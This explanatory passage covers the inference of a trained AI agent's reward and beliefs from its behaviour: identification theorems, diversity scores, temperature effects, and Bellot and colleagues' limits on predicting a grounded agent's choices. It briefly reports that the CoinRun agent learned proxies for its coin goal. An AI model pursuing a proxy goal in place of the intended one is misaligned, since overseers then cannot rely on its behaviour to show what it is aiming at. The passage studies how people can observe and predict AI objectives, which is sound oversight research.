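The bound does not require the tasks to be diverse. If every task is the same, the agent learns little about the person's reward, but it also has no further chance to make a mistake. An unfamiliar task may cause a mistake, but the demonstration that follows gives the agent new information. The task-eluder dimension similarly limits the number of surprises for any sequence of tasks.

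An agent that can choose its own tasks learns much faster. It can set up an environment where each state offers a choice between staying and moving to a reference state with reward 0. It then adjusts the task reward to run a binary search in all states at once. If all private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that can vary the task reward but not the environment. The accuracy of the recovered reward then depends on a diversity score, the smallest singular value of a matrix describing the outcomes of the available policies. If some combination of outcomes is the same under every policy, the score is zero and the agent can't learn the corresponding part of the reward.

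This agent pursues its estimate of the person's reward because its designers programmed it to. A network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning may not contain such an estimate, so an observer has to infer its objective from its behavior.

### Whether the premises hold for a trained network

The identification theorems assume that the agent is optimal for some reward, that this reward is the same in every environment, and that the agent knows how each environment works. Suppose a trained network presses the blue button 59% of the time in both the original and the swapped environment. The calculation returns the button reward, but there are at least three explanations:

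- The network wants to press the blue button.
- It wants to be in room 2 but believes that the buttons still work as they did in the original environment.
- It wants to be in room 2 in the original environment and in room 1 in the swapped one.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour in both environments, but only the second predicts that the network will switch to red if it learns how the swapped buttons work. Richens and colleagues' method for extracting an agent's model of its environment could reveal the false belief, but it requires an agent that competently pursues the goals it is given.

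An agent's reward could realistically change between environments. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so a single reward may not describe such a network well. An observer could always let the reward depend on the environment, but then evidence from one environment would not help identify the reward in another.

With only one environment, we cannot test the premise that the agent is optimal, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward. A second environment provides a partial test. With three or more actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so they usually have no solution unless a single reward fits both policies. The network in the example would pass this test under all three explanations.

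The theorems also require the agent's randomness to reflect how much it values each action. At a temperature of 0.01 instead of 1, an agent with the room reward would almost never press red in the original environment. The observer would learn that the agent prefers blue, but not by how much. Cao and colleagues note that very little can be said about the reward without an entropy bonus. In the bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the multiplier of ε̂ grows exponentially as the temperature falls, although another type of entropy avoids this. Their results also cover approximately optimal agents, with an extra error term.

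The rank test also scales poorly because it uses a matrix with 2|S| columns and requires the agent's policy in every state. This makes it infeasible for a network that acts on camera images. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features leaves fewer unknowns, but the observer must then choose the right features.

### What observers can predict when beliefs are uncertain

Bellot and colleagues study the opposite situation, where the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize but not what it believes. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment, though its beliefs about why those effects occur may be wrong. The observer wants to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

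In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is either normal or raised to a certain level. The system knows how often each treatment succeeds at each level. It must then treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at the raised level. Only two-fifths of the patients in the training data have that level, and the data contain no information about how the others would respond if theirs were raised too.

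Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the training data. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the first would succeed in 80% and the second in 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

Observers can sometimes rule out a decision anyway. If the system gets no other information about the patient, it must prefer treatment d to treatment d* whenever

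P_d(raised, success) + P_d*(raised, failure) > 1,

where each term is the share of all training patients with that combination under the given treatment. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 when d is the second treatment and 0.2 when d is the first, so neither can be ruled out. But suppose 90% of training patients had raised blood pressure, and that 80% of them recovered with the second treatment and 20% with the first. The sum would be 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose the first treatment.

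The condition cannot hold if at most half the training patients have raised blood pressure under either treatment. Whenever it fails, some grounded agent with the same training behaviour would make the opposite choice. More data from the same environment would not help, because the limit already assumes that the observer knows all the probabilities. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone does not reveal whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair or harmful.
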